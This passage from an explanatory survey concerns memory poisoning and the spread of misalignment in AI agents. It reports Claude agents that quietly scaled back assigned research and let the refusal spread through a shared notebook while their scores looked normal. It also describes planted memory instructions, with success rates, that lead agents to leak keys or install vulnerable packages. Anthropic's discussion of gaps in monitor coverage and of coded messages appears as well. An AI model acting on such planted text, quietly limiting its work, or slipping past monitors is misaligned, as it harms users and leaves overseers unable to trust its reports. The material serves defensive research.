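The results also depended on the product around the model. GPT-5.5 saved false memories far less often when Pulipaka and colleagues presented documents and memory tools in the style of Claude or Gemini. They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live chat products and planted the memory 24 times in ChatGPT, 24 in Claude and 22 in Kimi. They chose attacks that had already worked in the laboratory, so these results confirm that the problem exists in real products but do not estimate how often a random attempt would succeed.

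### Bad instructions in a coding agent's files

Gadgil and colleagues studied what happens after a bad instruction has reached the plain text files that coding agents use as memory. In an invented workspace, they planted instructions to expose a private key, install an outdated software package with known security holes, or recommend a particular credit card. They then gave the agent an ordinary job and ran each test ten times.

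| Model | Exposed the key | Installed the package | Recommended the card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80% | 100% | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 80% | 100% |

The stronger models never exposed the key, but they usually installed the package, which looked like a normal project requirement. GPT-5.2 never installed the package itself, but it accepted the instruction as legitimate, left the installation to the user, and moved the instruction into the most trusted file in the workspace.

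Ten trials give only a rough estimate. Haiku exposed the key in 80 per cent of runs here, but in 60 per cent of another set of first sessions under the same conditions. The columns also cannot be compared with one another, because each instruction was in a different file.

A poisoned memory can spread into a project's code. Haiku's rate of exposing the key rose from 60 per cent in the first session to 100 per cent in the second. The model had written the harmful code into the project during the first session, and in the second it found that code and treated it as established practice. By then, deleting the instruction from memory would not have been enough, because the harmful code was also in the project.

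By contrast, when Opus 4.7 recognised the credit card instruction as an attack, it ignored the instruction, warned the user and offered to delete it, but usually left the file unchanged. Over these repeated sessions, Opus followed the planted instructions 27 per cent of the time on average, but the instructions stayed in the file in 97 per cent of cases. The GPT models more often deleted the instruction about the key and replaced it with a rule against such requests. Leaving the file alone is defensible, since few people want an agent to rewrite their instructions on a suspicion. But if a user ignores the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, that model will have to deal with the instruction.

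During early exploration, Gadgil and colleagues also tried to get the agents to write bad instructions into their own instruction files after reading outside material, but these attempts did not easily succeed. Pulipaka and colleagues reported high saving rates in *Hidden in Memory*, and differences between the studies may explain the contrast. They searched systematically for attacks, and they tested assistants whose memory tools exist to save facts about users, whereas coding agents seem to treat their instruction files as more privileged. The early attempts are not enough to show that those files are safe from a determined attacker.

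### Why checks at the moment of saving fall short

The obvious defence is to inspect each memory before saving it. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested this and other defences with 1,227 cases and ten models. In the simplest cases, a single record was plainly harmful. In others, the attacker split the harm across several records that each looked harmless. For example, one note might mention that a company has two servers, another that the newer one is faster, and a third might give its address. These notes lead an agent to send its work to the attacker only when combined. In the remaining cases, a record had no effect until a particular situation arose, such as preparing a monthly report.

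The table shows how often the planted memory produced the attacker's intended answer, averaged over the models.

| Defence | One harmful record | Harm split across records | Harm that waits | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.4% | 51.7% | 76.7% | 62.6% |
| Favour reliable sources at retrieval | 43.7% | 17.0% | 71.8% | 52.4% |
| Check consistency before saving | 4.8% | 22.5% | 27.8% | 20.1% |
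| Have a language model judge before saving | 12.1% | 22.4% | 19.2% | 17.8% |
| Combine several defences | 3.9% | 11.6% | 14.2% | 10.7% |

These defences barely affected ordinary tasks, where accuracy stayed near 94 per cent. Checking records before saving them removed most of the harm from obvious attacks but much less from other attacks, because a filter has no basis for rejecting a record that is harmless when it arrives. Stricter filtering would also reject legitimate notes about servers. Weighing sources at retrieval helped mainly against split attacks, which fail if even one piece is missing. Even the combined defence let through more than one attack in ten.

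Gao and colleagues confirmed that the planted records were the cause by removing them and running the task again, after which between 89 and 96 per cent of the corrupted answers became normal. They also found that a memory built from summaries was somewhat harder to poison than one that kept whole passages, because summarising weakened the planted text. In the office experiments, however, summaries had made accidental leaks worse, so a designer choosing a memory format for safety has to decide whether poisoning or accidental leaks matter more.

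*Hidden in Memory* found that warnings in the model's instructions were an unreliable defence. With a plain warning against saving memories from documents, GPT-5.5 still saved 95 per cent of the false memories about conversation. An automatically refined warning cut this to about 1 per cent, and Kimi K2.6's rate to 6 per cent. When Pulipaka and colleagues let the attack adapt to the refined warning, the rates rose to 15 per cent for GPT-5.5 and 65 per cent for Kimi K2.6. Marking outside text as untrusted worked well for some models but poorly for GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek. Detectors looked more promising. One type used the model's internal activity and could usually tell poisoned documents from clean ones after training on as few as 125 documents, though a detector for one model needed extra work to transfer to another.

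*Forgetting is Not Always Bad* (2026) describes a defence that lets suspicious memories fade while strengthening useful ones. On one agent that works with medical records, it cut the success of an attack by more than 95 per cent. The paper acknowledges that poisoned and honest memories can be closely entangled, which makes it hard to decide which ones are suspicious.

### Confirming each value before use

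The system in *PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trusts only what the user typed and what a person or another model has confirmed at a gate, without judging whether a memory is malicious. The main agent sees an opaque label in place of any other text in memory, and a separate model with no tools reads the untrusted store. For example, before the agent can send a message to a stored email address, the gate displays the exact address, its source and the user's original request, and the person or model approves or refuses.

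Jiang and colleagues showed with a computer-checked proof that, for a single user, outside material can reach a sensitive action only if someone has confirmed that exact value for that tool. They also proved that hidden material can otherwise affect the agent's behaviour only by changing what the gate displays.

They compared this design with others on Trojan Hippo, a test in which a planted memory stays inactive until a later session. The percentages below show average performance on useful memory tasks and the attack success rate.

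| Set-up | Kimi K2.5: useful tasks | Kimi K2.5: attacks | GPT-5.4: useful tasks | GPT-5.4: attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 7% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| Searchable memory, no defence | 68% | 80% | 99% | 20% |
| Same memory with A-MemGuard | 66% | 70% | 84% | 25% |
| Same memory with LLM-Auditor | 68% | 0% | 92% | 0% |
| PerMIT, with the model as verifier | 91% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The first row shows that no attack succeeded against a stateless agent, but that the agent could do almost none of the useful tasks, most of which require remembering something. The other rows show that the attacks can also be stopped without removing memory, though a defence that works for one model may fail for another. LLM-Auditor stopped every attack on these two models but let through 5 per cent of attacks on a third, GLM-5.

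Jiang and colleagues also ran PerMIT with a gate that approved everything. Attacks succeeded at most 10 per cent of the time, so much of the protection in this test came from keeping untrusted text away from the main agent. The proofs guarantee only that a decision takes place, not that it is correct, and a hurried user may approve the wrong address. Approval also covers an exact value and a tool, not a purpose or a period, so permission carries over from task to task. An address approved for one invoice stays approved for later messages with different contents. Jiang and colleagues have not yet tested attackers who tailor their text to fool a live verifier.

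### What people have seen in real use

The clearest evidence from outside the laboratory concerns advertising. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported attempts to plant lasting recommendations in several companies' assistants. Some websites had a "Summarize with AI" button that also sent the assistant a hidden request to remember the site's owner as a trusted source or to recommend it first. Microsoft found more than 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries. It also found that the attempts varied in effectiveness, and its count of prompts does not measure how many users now get biased advice.

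Coding agents have faced more serious attacks. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which malicious add-ons from ClawHub, a site for sharing agent skills, altered agents' memory files to make the attack last. They also describe a demonstration in which Cisco researchers used a malicious software package to change Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. The changes persisted after a restart. Anthropic fixed the flaw that made this possible.

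Evidence on long conversations comes mostly from individual tragedies and litigation. A court has combined several mental health cases involving ChatGPT in a single California proceeding, which may eventually produce more detailed records than the companies have published. Kasneci and Kasneci accept that current research does not establish how common memory failures are in deployed systems, but argue that developers should already be testing safety across sessions.

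Harm from ordinary accumulation is probably the hardest to notice. An attack leaves a strange instruction that someone may find, but when an assistant reuses an old address or another client's figure, the reply looks like any other mistake. Few people would think to check whether memory caused it by resending the message with memory switched off.

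## Safety arguments and design limits for systems that keep state, 2025–2026

Most experiments on memory test for leaks, bad advice and planted instructions. Some AI safety researchers also worry about a worse case, in which one running copy of a model picks up a harmful aim and passes it to other copies. Anthropic publishes reports on how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe, and part of its argument is that such an aim could not easily spread unnoticed.

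### How a harmful aim would have to spread

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) deals mainly with Claude Opus 4.6 and its use inside the company. A model is misaligned if it acts on aims its developer did not intend. Anthropic thought its tests would probably have caught misalignment that appeared in many kinds of situations. It was less confident about catching context-dependent misalignment, which appears only when a model receives certain unusual inputs, because testers may never try those inputs.

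Suppose one running copy of the model, called an instance, meets such an input while it is working on code. Anthropic's argument then goes roughly like this:

1. The instance is very unlikely to have the means to cause a catastrophe within a single context window.
2. It would therefore have to pass its aims or its plan to other instances, or to its own later context windows through compaction.
3. The available channels, such as shared code and internal messages, carry plain text that employees or automatic monitors check.
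4. If a large piece of such text reached hundreds of instances over a few days, at least one person would probably come across it.
5. Most routes to catastrophe take at least a few days to become irreversible, so people could probably stop the spread in time.

Anthropic adds that the first attempt to spread a plan might fail, or might make other instances behave so erratically that someone would notice.

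All instances have the same weights, so in principle each could work out the same plan without sharing it. Anthropic argues that Opus 4.6 reasons too poorly without writing its thoughts down to do this often and escape detection. It also expects, "without direct evidence", that the model does not generally hide coded messages in its output. It thinks the limit on hidden messages probably also applies within a single session that uses memory, compaction or helper agents.

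The argument allows information to carry over between instances but depends on people being able to see it. Its first step depends on a different part of boundedness, the limited length of an episode.

Step 4 is an argument from numbers. If each of n people has an independent chance p of noticing the text, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each of 300 people independently has a 1 per cent chance of noticing the text, the chance that at least one of them notices it is about 95 per cent. But if they all read the same automatic summary and it leaves the text out, the group is hardly more likely to notice it than one person would be.

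Anthropic acknowledged that its automatic monitors did not cover all internal use, and that it was not confident employees would report every important kind of bad behaviour. The monitors did not cover customers' use at all, so the argument gives little assurance about a business whose own agents share a memory store.

### The April and August reports

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) repeated most of this argument in April for Claude Mythos Preview, a considerably more capable model. Among several changes, it left out the claim about a single context window. Anthropic gave no reason, but the claim would have been harder to defend for a model that staff often used on tasks lasting hours or a day.

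In the April report, Anthropic also conceded that people might not be able to interpret every text message, and that models might find channels nobody monitors. It considered the remaining risk low, partly because recent models often struggle to write complex ciphers. It added a discussion of agents influencing one another over the open internet, and judged that risk low because few outsiders had access to the model. In February, Anthropic had expected to have time to stop most catastrophes, but in April it claimed this only for attacks that take days or do recoverable damage.

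These changes make the argument narrower and more believable. Anthropic's overall rating was "very low, but higher than for previous models".

Elsewhere in the April report, a short calculation depends on carry-over in a less obvious way. Suppose a model has n good opportunities to do serious harm and takes each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that it makes exactly one attempt is

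P(exactly one) = np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

The probability of exactly one attempt is highest when p equals 1/n. That maximum is 4/9, or about 44 per cent, with three opportunities, and falls to about 37 per cent with many. So even a model that had chosen the ideal p would probably make either no attempt or more than one, and repeated attempts give monitors more chances to catch it.

The calculation assumes each decision is independent, which is close to Drexler's condition that copies decide without knowing what other copies have done. If instances share a record of past actions, their decisions may not be independent, so the calculation is less reassuring. Anthropic already makes an exception for an attempt that changes the weights or prompts of later instances.

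In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) reorganised the case for newer models into eight claims. A reader's guide on LessWrong, *making sense of the misalignment risk model in the anthropic*, treats as central the claim that the models are unlikely to be good at deliberately undermining oversight. Another claim relies on a chain of four steps: a misaligned model would probably try more than once, many of its attempts would be monitored, the monitors would probably catch at least one, and Anthropic would probably then limit the harm.

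Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from very low to low, citing recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi was sceptical of the four-step chain, partly because dangerous misalignment might look like the milder kinds that Anthropic already detects and tolerates.

### A refusal that spread through a notebook

The August report also describes a real case of behaviour spreading between instances. According to *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an article on the report, Anthropic asked several Claude agents to find training data that looks harmless but makes a model misaligned. The agents shared a notebook and sent their datasets to an automatic scoring system.

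One agent objected that it was in effect designing data to get past safety monitoring. It accepted that the research was legitimate, but decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this decision in the notebook. Later agents did the same. The scores still looked normal. Three days later, someone who thought progress was slow opened the notebook and found that the refusal had spread to several agents.

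The incident partly supports Anthropic's argument. The agents communicated in plain text, a person who read it understood the problem, and the discovery came within a few days. But nobody found the problem through routine reading. The researchers were mostly following scores, datasets and summaries, so the number of agents did little to increase the chance of discovery. The first agent also did not behave erratically.

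The attitude that spread was also much simpler than the complex plans Anthropic had in mind in February. A short note was enough to spread it, probably because the other agents were instances of similar models and were already inclined to agree. Evidence that models struggle to share complicated plans is little help in judging whether they can share a simple attitude.

thezvi guessed that this was a failure of process and perhaps of trust, and argued that a model with objections should be free to refuse openly. That is a reasonable view of the first agent. It is less reassuring about the later ones, because their behaviour depended partly on what an earlier agent had written. Next time the note could contain something worse than a scruple.

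### Redwood's objection

After the April report, Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on safeguards against misaligned AI, took up the general problem in *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment*. Redwood argues that a model can begin a deployment with mostly benign aims and develop dangerous ones while people are using it. It considers this the most plausible way for a model to become consistently hostile to its developer in the near future, though still quite unlikely with current models.

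The more familiar worry is deceptive alignment, in which a model already has harmful aims during testing and hides them. Hiding them from most tests would take considerable skill. Less capable models could pass the tests and develop harmful aims only after release, because they would have nothing to hide during testing.

Redwood Research argues that changing a model's input may be enough to spread a bad tendency, in answer to the objection that models are stateless because "they only ever see their current input". For example, one instance might write code that reflects the tendency, and another might continue the pattern when it reads that code, without either of them planning anything. Text on the internet could have the same effect.

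Redwood's real-world example is xAI's chatbot Grok, which for a time often called itself MechaHitler on X. Redwood sees this as a character trait that spread during deployment. It is a good example of public text affecting later answers, but weak evidence about hidden aims, because the behaviour was obvious.

Aims that extend beyond the current task are especially likely to spread, because an instance that has one can advance it by getting other instances to work towards it. This supports Drexler's argument for goals that end with the task, even in systems that are no longer protected by forgetting.

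Redwood expects the risk to grow as companies give models more ways to keep state, such as persistent memory, continual learning and access to more of a company's internal context. A simple model of contagion shows why. Suppose a harmful note stays in a shared store for T days, s sessions read it each day, and each of them has a chance a of adopting the behaviour and leaving a similar note. On average, one note leads to

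R = s × T × a

further notes. With ten readers a day, a lifetime of two days and a 4 per cent chance of adoption, R is 0.8, and the spread will probably die out after about five notes in total. If the store keeps notes for 30 days, R is 12, and the behaviour spreads quickly until someone intervenes or there are no new sessions left to affect. The numbers are invented, but they show that a longer memory can turn a tendency that dies out into one that grows, even if the model itself stays the same.

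Redwood Research thought Anthropic's April analysis was largely good and agreed with its assessment of the risk from Mythos Preview, but objected that the rest of the report did not take the analysis into account and implicitly assumed that a model's aims would stay the same throughout a deployment. Redwood also pointed out that Anthropic relied heavily on the model's limited ability to plan carefully over a long period, which Redwood expects to disappear soon. A record of safe deployments would then be weaker evidence, because the next model would be more capable than the models in that record.

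Redwood wants developers to treat spread as a separate risk and to assess whether a model's motives stay stable during deployment. It found no explicit discussion of the problem in the reports it checked from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, xAI and Meta. It credited only Anthropic's April report with discussing the problem, although the February report had already made nearly the same argument.

### Are the copies still history-blind?

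Drexler's argument against collusion relied on fixed copies of a system that were "hence memory-free" and made "history-blind" decisions. But being fixed does not make a system memory-free, because an agent with fixed weights and an empty context window is no longer history-blind once it reads a notebook that other agents have written in.

To meet Drexler's condition, a designer would have to control everything a copy reads, including shared code, web pages and messages. Few useful coding agents could work that way, since their job is to build on what others have done. Anthropic relies on the weaker condition that history may pass between instances if people can read it. This is more practical for a company, but unlike a truly history-blind system, it works only if someone reads the text.

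Drexler also wanted the systems that check one another to be diverse, but Anthropic uses Claude models to monitor other Claude models. Anthropic looked for signs that these models might cover for one another for its February report. Researchers read transcripts for tens of hours and found few important misses and no sign of deliberate score tampering. They saw nothing concerning in small tests that gave a monitor a reason to overlook another instance's bad behaviour, though another Claude model did most of the grading. Opus 4.6 showed effectively no preference for its own work, while Sonnet 4.5 showed a modest one.

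These results are good evidence against simple favouritism. They are weaker evidence about shared blind spots, since two similar models may both miss a problem without either favouring the other.

The monitor is probably the easiest part of such a system to run without memory. If it starts afresh on each transcript and cannot write anything the agents will read, it has no opportunity to develop a tacit agreement with them. But it will miss patterns that appear only across several sessions. A developer could run one monitor with memory and one without, and investigate cases where they disagree.

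### Six questions about a stored record

*Always-On Agents*, a June 2026 survey by Ding and colleagues, argues that checking one episode at a time is no longer enough once stored information can authorise later actions. The current prompt may be harmless and the tool call may look authorised, but the call may rely on a permission that should have ended last month. A wrong change to the store can also produce a correct answer today and cause harm later.

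They propose six questions to ask about anything a system stores. Suppose a letting agency's assistant has saved the instruction "Approve repairs up to £200 for Flat 3". The answers might be:

| Property | Question | Answer for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Who or what allows it to influence an action? | The flat's owner, while she is abroad in August |
| Scope | Which people, tasks, tools and periods does it apply to? | Repairs to Flat 3 in August |
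| Mutability | Can it change, expire or be locked? | The owner can change or cancel it |
| Provenance | Where did it come from, and how has it changed? | Her email of 28 July, which the model shortened |
| Recoverability | Can people undo its effects? | They can cancel a booking but not a finished repair |
| Actionability | Is it evidence, a preference, a policy, a skill or a commitment? | A policy that lets the assistant spend money |

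The answers affect one another. This record lets the assistant spend money, so it needs a more reliable source and a clearer end date than a note that the owner prefers morning appointments. Ding and colleagues observe that current systems tend to store and trust both kinds of record in the same way.

### Five rules that should always hold

Ding and colleagues also propose five invariants, which are conditions that should stay true however the system changes its records. Each has a plain meaning for the letting agency:

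- **Authority monotonicity:** a record can influence an action only while its permission is still valid. In September, the assistant can't use the owner's August permission to book a plumber.
- **Scope non-expansion:** the system can't silently apply a record more widely. When it merges its notes, the £200 limit for Flat 3 must not become a rule for the whole building.
- **Deletion propagation:** deleting a record also removes its content from copies and summaries. If a tenant asks the agency to delete the medical reason for a late payment, the monthly summary must lose it too.
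- **Provenance preservation:** a shortened record still shows where it came from. "The tenant thinks the boiler was serviced in March" must not become "The boiler was serviced in March."
- **Rollback traceability:** people can trace each action to the records behind it. If a contractor's bank details turn out to be forged, the agency can find every payment that relied on them.

A system that resets after each task satisfies all five rules automatically, because no record remains that could violate them. Ding and colleagues call such a system safe in a narrow sense but useless for work that continues over time.

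Of the 435 works in the survey, 160 deal with mutability, but only 72 deal with authority and only 27 offer any form of rollback. The survey covers published research, not products, so these figures don't show how many companies have good controls. The rollback count also combines two different capabilities, recovering an interrupted session and undoing the work of a scheduled agent.

Ding and colleagues consider the objection that this neglect is sensible because most stored information is disposable, someone who finds a wrong preference can overwrite it, and many agents serve one trusted user. They accept this for short-lived information and limit their claim to records that are both lasting and consequential, such as credentials and lists of unfinished tasks.

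That is a fair answer, but designers may not know in advance which records will matter. Ding and colleagues themselves give the example of a preference for fast checkout that builds up over many conversations until the agent treats it as permission to skip confirming a purchase.

The paper also proposes a test of these rules, the Always-On Evaluation Protocol, which uses a sequence of events and snapshots of what the system has stored. For example, a tester could save a permission, withdraw it and check whether the stored record has changed correctly. The protocol scores the system's answers, such changes to its stored records, and its ability to recover from mistakes.

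A small pilot by Ding and colleagues found that current memory wrappers, the software that adds memory to a model, do not expose some of the information the test needs. A tester may be able to see that a note exists but not who authorised it or which summaries came from it. This finding does not measure how often the systems break the rules. Ding and colleagues list running the protocol on real systems as an open problem.

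### Limits that designers can set

Designers can choose options between full memory and none. The limits below mostly restrict what a system carries over from one task to the next, so designers also need budgets and tool permissions to control what it can do during a task.

A temporary chat that neither reads nor writes memory stops the memory feature from carrying information between conversations. The user loses personalisation and may have to mention an allergy again before asking for a recipe. They also have to choose this mode at the start, before they know whether the conversation will turn to something they don't want saved. A temporary chat can still be long and cover any subject, and if the assistant can edit files, its changes will remain after the chat ends.

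Expiry limits how long carry-over lasts. For a permission, it also restores the time limit of the original task, as when the letting agency's authority to approve repairs ends with August. Expiry also keeps the store from growing indefinitely. A system that saves ten notes a day and keeps each for 90 days will level off at 900 notes, compared with 3,650 after one year without expiry. This matters because agents in the office experiments made more unsafe disclosures as their memories grew.

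Expiry removes useful facts along with useless ones. Ding and colleagues cite research showing that people's habits, preferences and circumstances change at different speeds, so no single expiry period suits them all. A reasonable default is to let permissions expire quickly and keep stable facts for longer. Letting a memory fade, so that the system retrieves it less often, should not count as deletion, because the content is still stored.

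Giving each task its own memory restores some limits on scope. If the medical practice's assistant had kept a separate store for each patient, it could not have retrieved one patient's history while answering another. When 20 tasks share one store, there are 380 ways for one task to influence another (20 × 19). Dividing the tasks into five groups of four, each with its own store, reduces that to 60 (5 × 4 × 3).

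Separating memories also hides useful connections. An assistant with a separate memory for each flat would not notice that three flats had reported the same boiler fault. Ding and colleagues note that existing systems usually fix the boundaries between memories at the design stage, with no good way to handle a record that later belongs somewhere else.

Starting with a fresh context removes the text that built up in earlier work, so any problem that exists only in that text ends there. It doesn't change files, so new Claude agents with empty context windows would still have read the refusal in the shared notebook. A fresh context also loses useful reasons and failed attempts, which the next agent may have to rediscover. Writing them down avoids this but can also pass problems on to the next agent. A person could read each handoff before the next agent receives it, which is practical for a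 few handoffs a day but not for thousands.

If a person must approve everything the system saves, information can still carry over, but only when that person agrees. Reviewing sixty requests a day at 15 seconds each takes 15 minutes, and a person who approves nearly all of them will probably stop reading carefully. Even a careful person can miss an attack that is split across several harmless-looking notes, as the poisoning experiments showed. It makes more sense to require approval only for records that let the system spend money, send messages or share data, and to let it store ordinary preferences without asking.

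Deletion can end carry-over, but only if it reaches every copy. According to Ding and colleagues, a typical deletion changes the main store but leaves the same content in summaries and search data. To find these copies, the system has to record which notes went into each summary. If someone deletes one of 50 notes behind a summary, the system has to write a new summary from the other 49, which uses computing power and may lose a useful conclusion.

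Complete deletion can also conflict with the need to trace past actions. The letting agency may need to explain why it waived a tenant's late fee, while the tenant wants the medical reason deleted. The agency could record that a deleted note justified the decision, without keeping the note's contents. An investigator could then see that there was a reason but not judge whether it was a good one.

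Rollback returns the whole system to an earlier saved state. This can restore a clean starting point after something goes wrong, but it discards good work along with bad. If an agent saves 40 notes a day and someone discovers a false one after ten days, a full rollback could discard 400 notes. With good records of where each note came from, the owner might need to repair only the few that relied on the false one.

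Restoring an old state can also bring back withdrawn permissions and deleted notes, so the system has to withdraw and delete them again. For reasons like this, Ding and colleagues treat rollback as a possible target for attackers. Rollback also doesn't remove a tendency that comes from the model itself. Anthropic could have restored the shared notebook to the version before the refusal, but another agent with the same weights might well have written the same note again.
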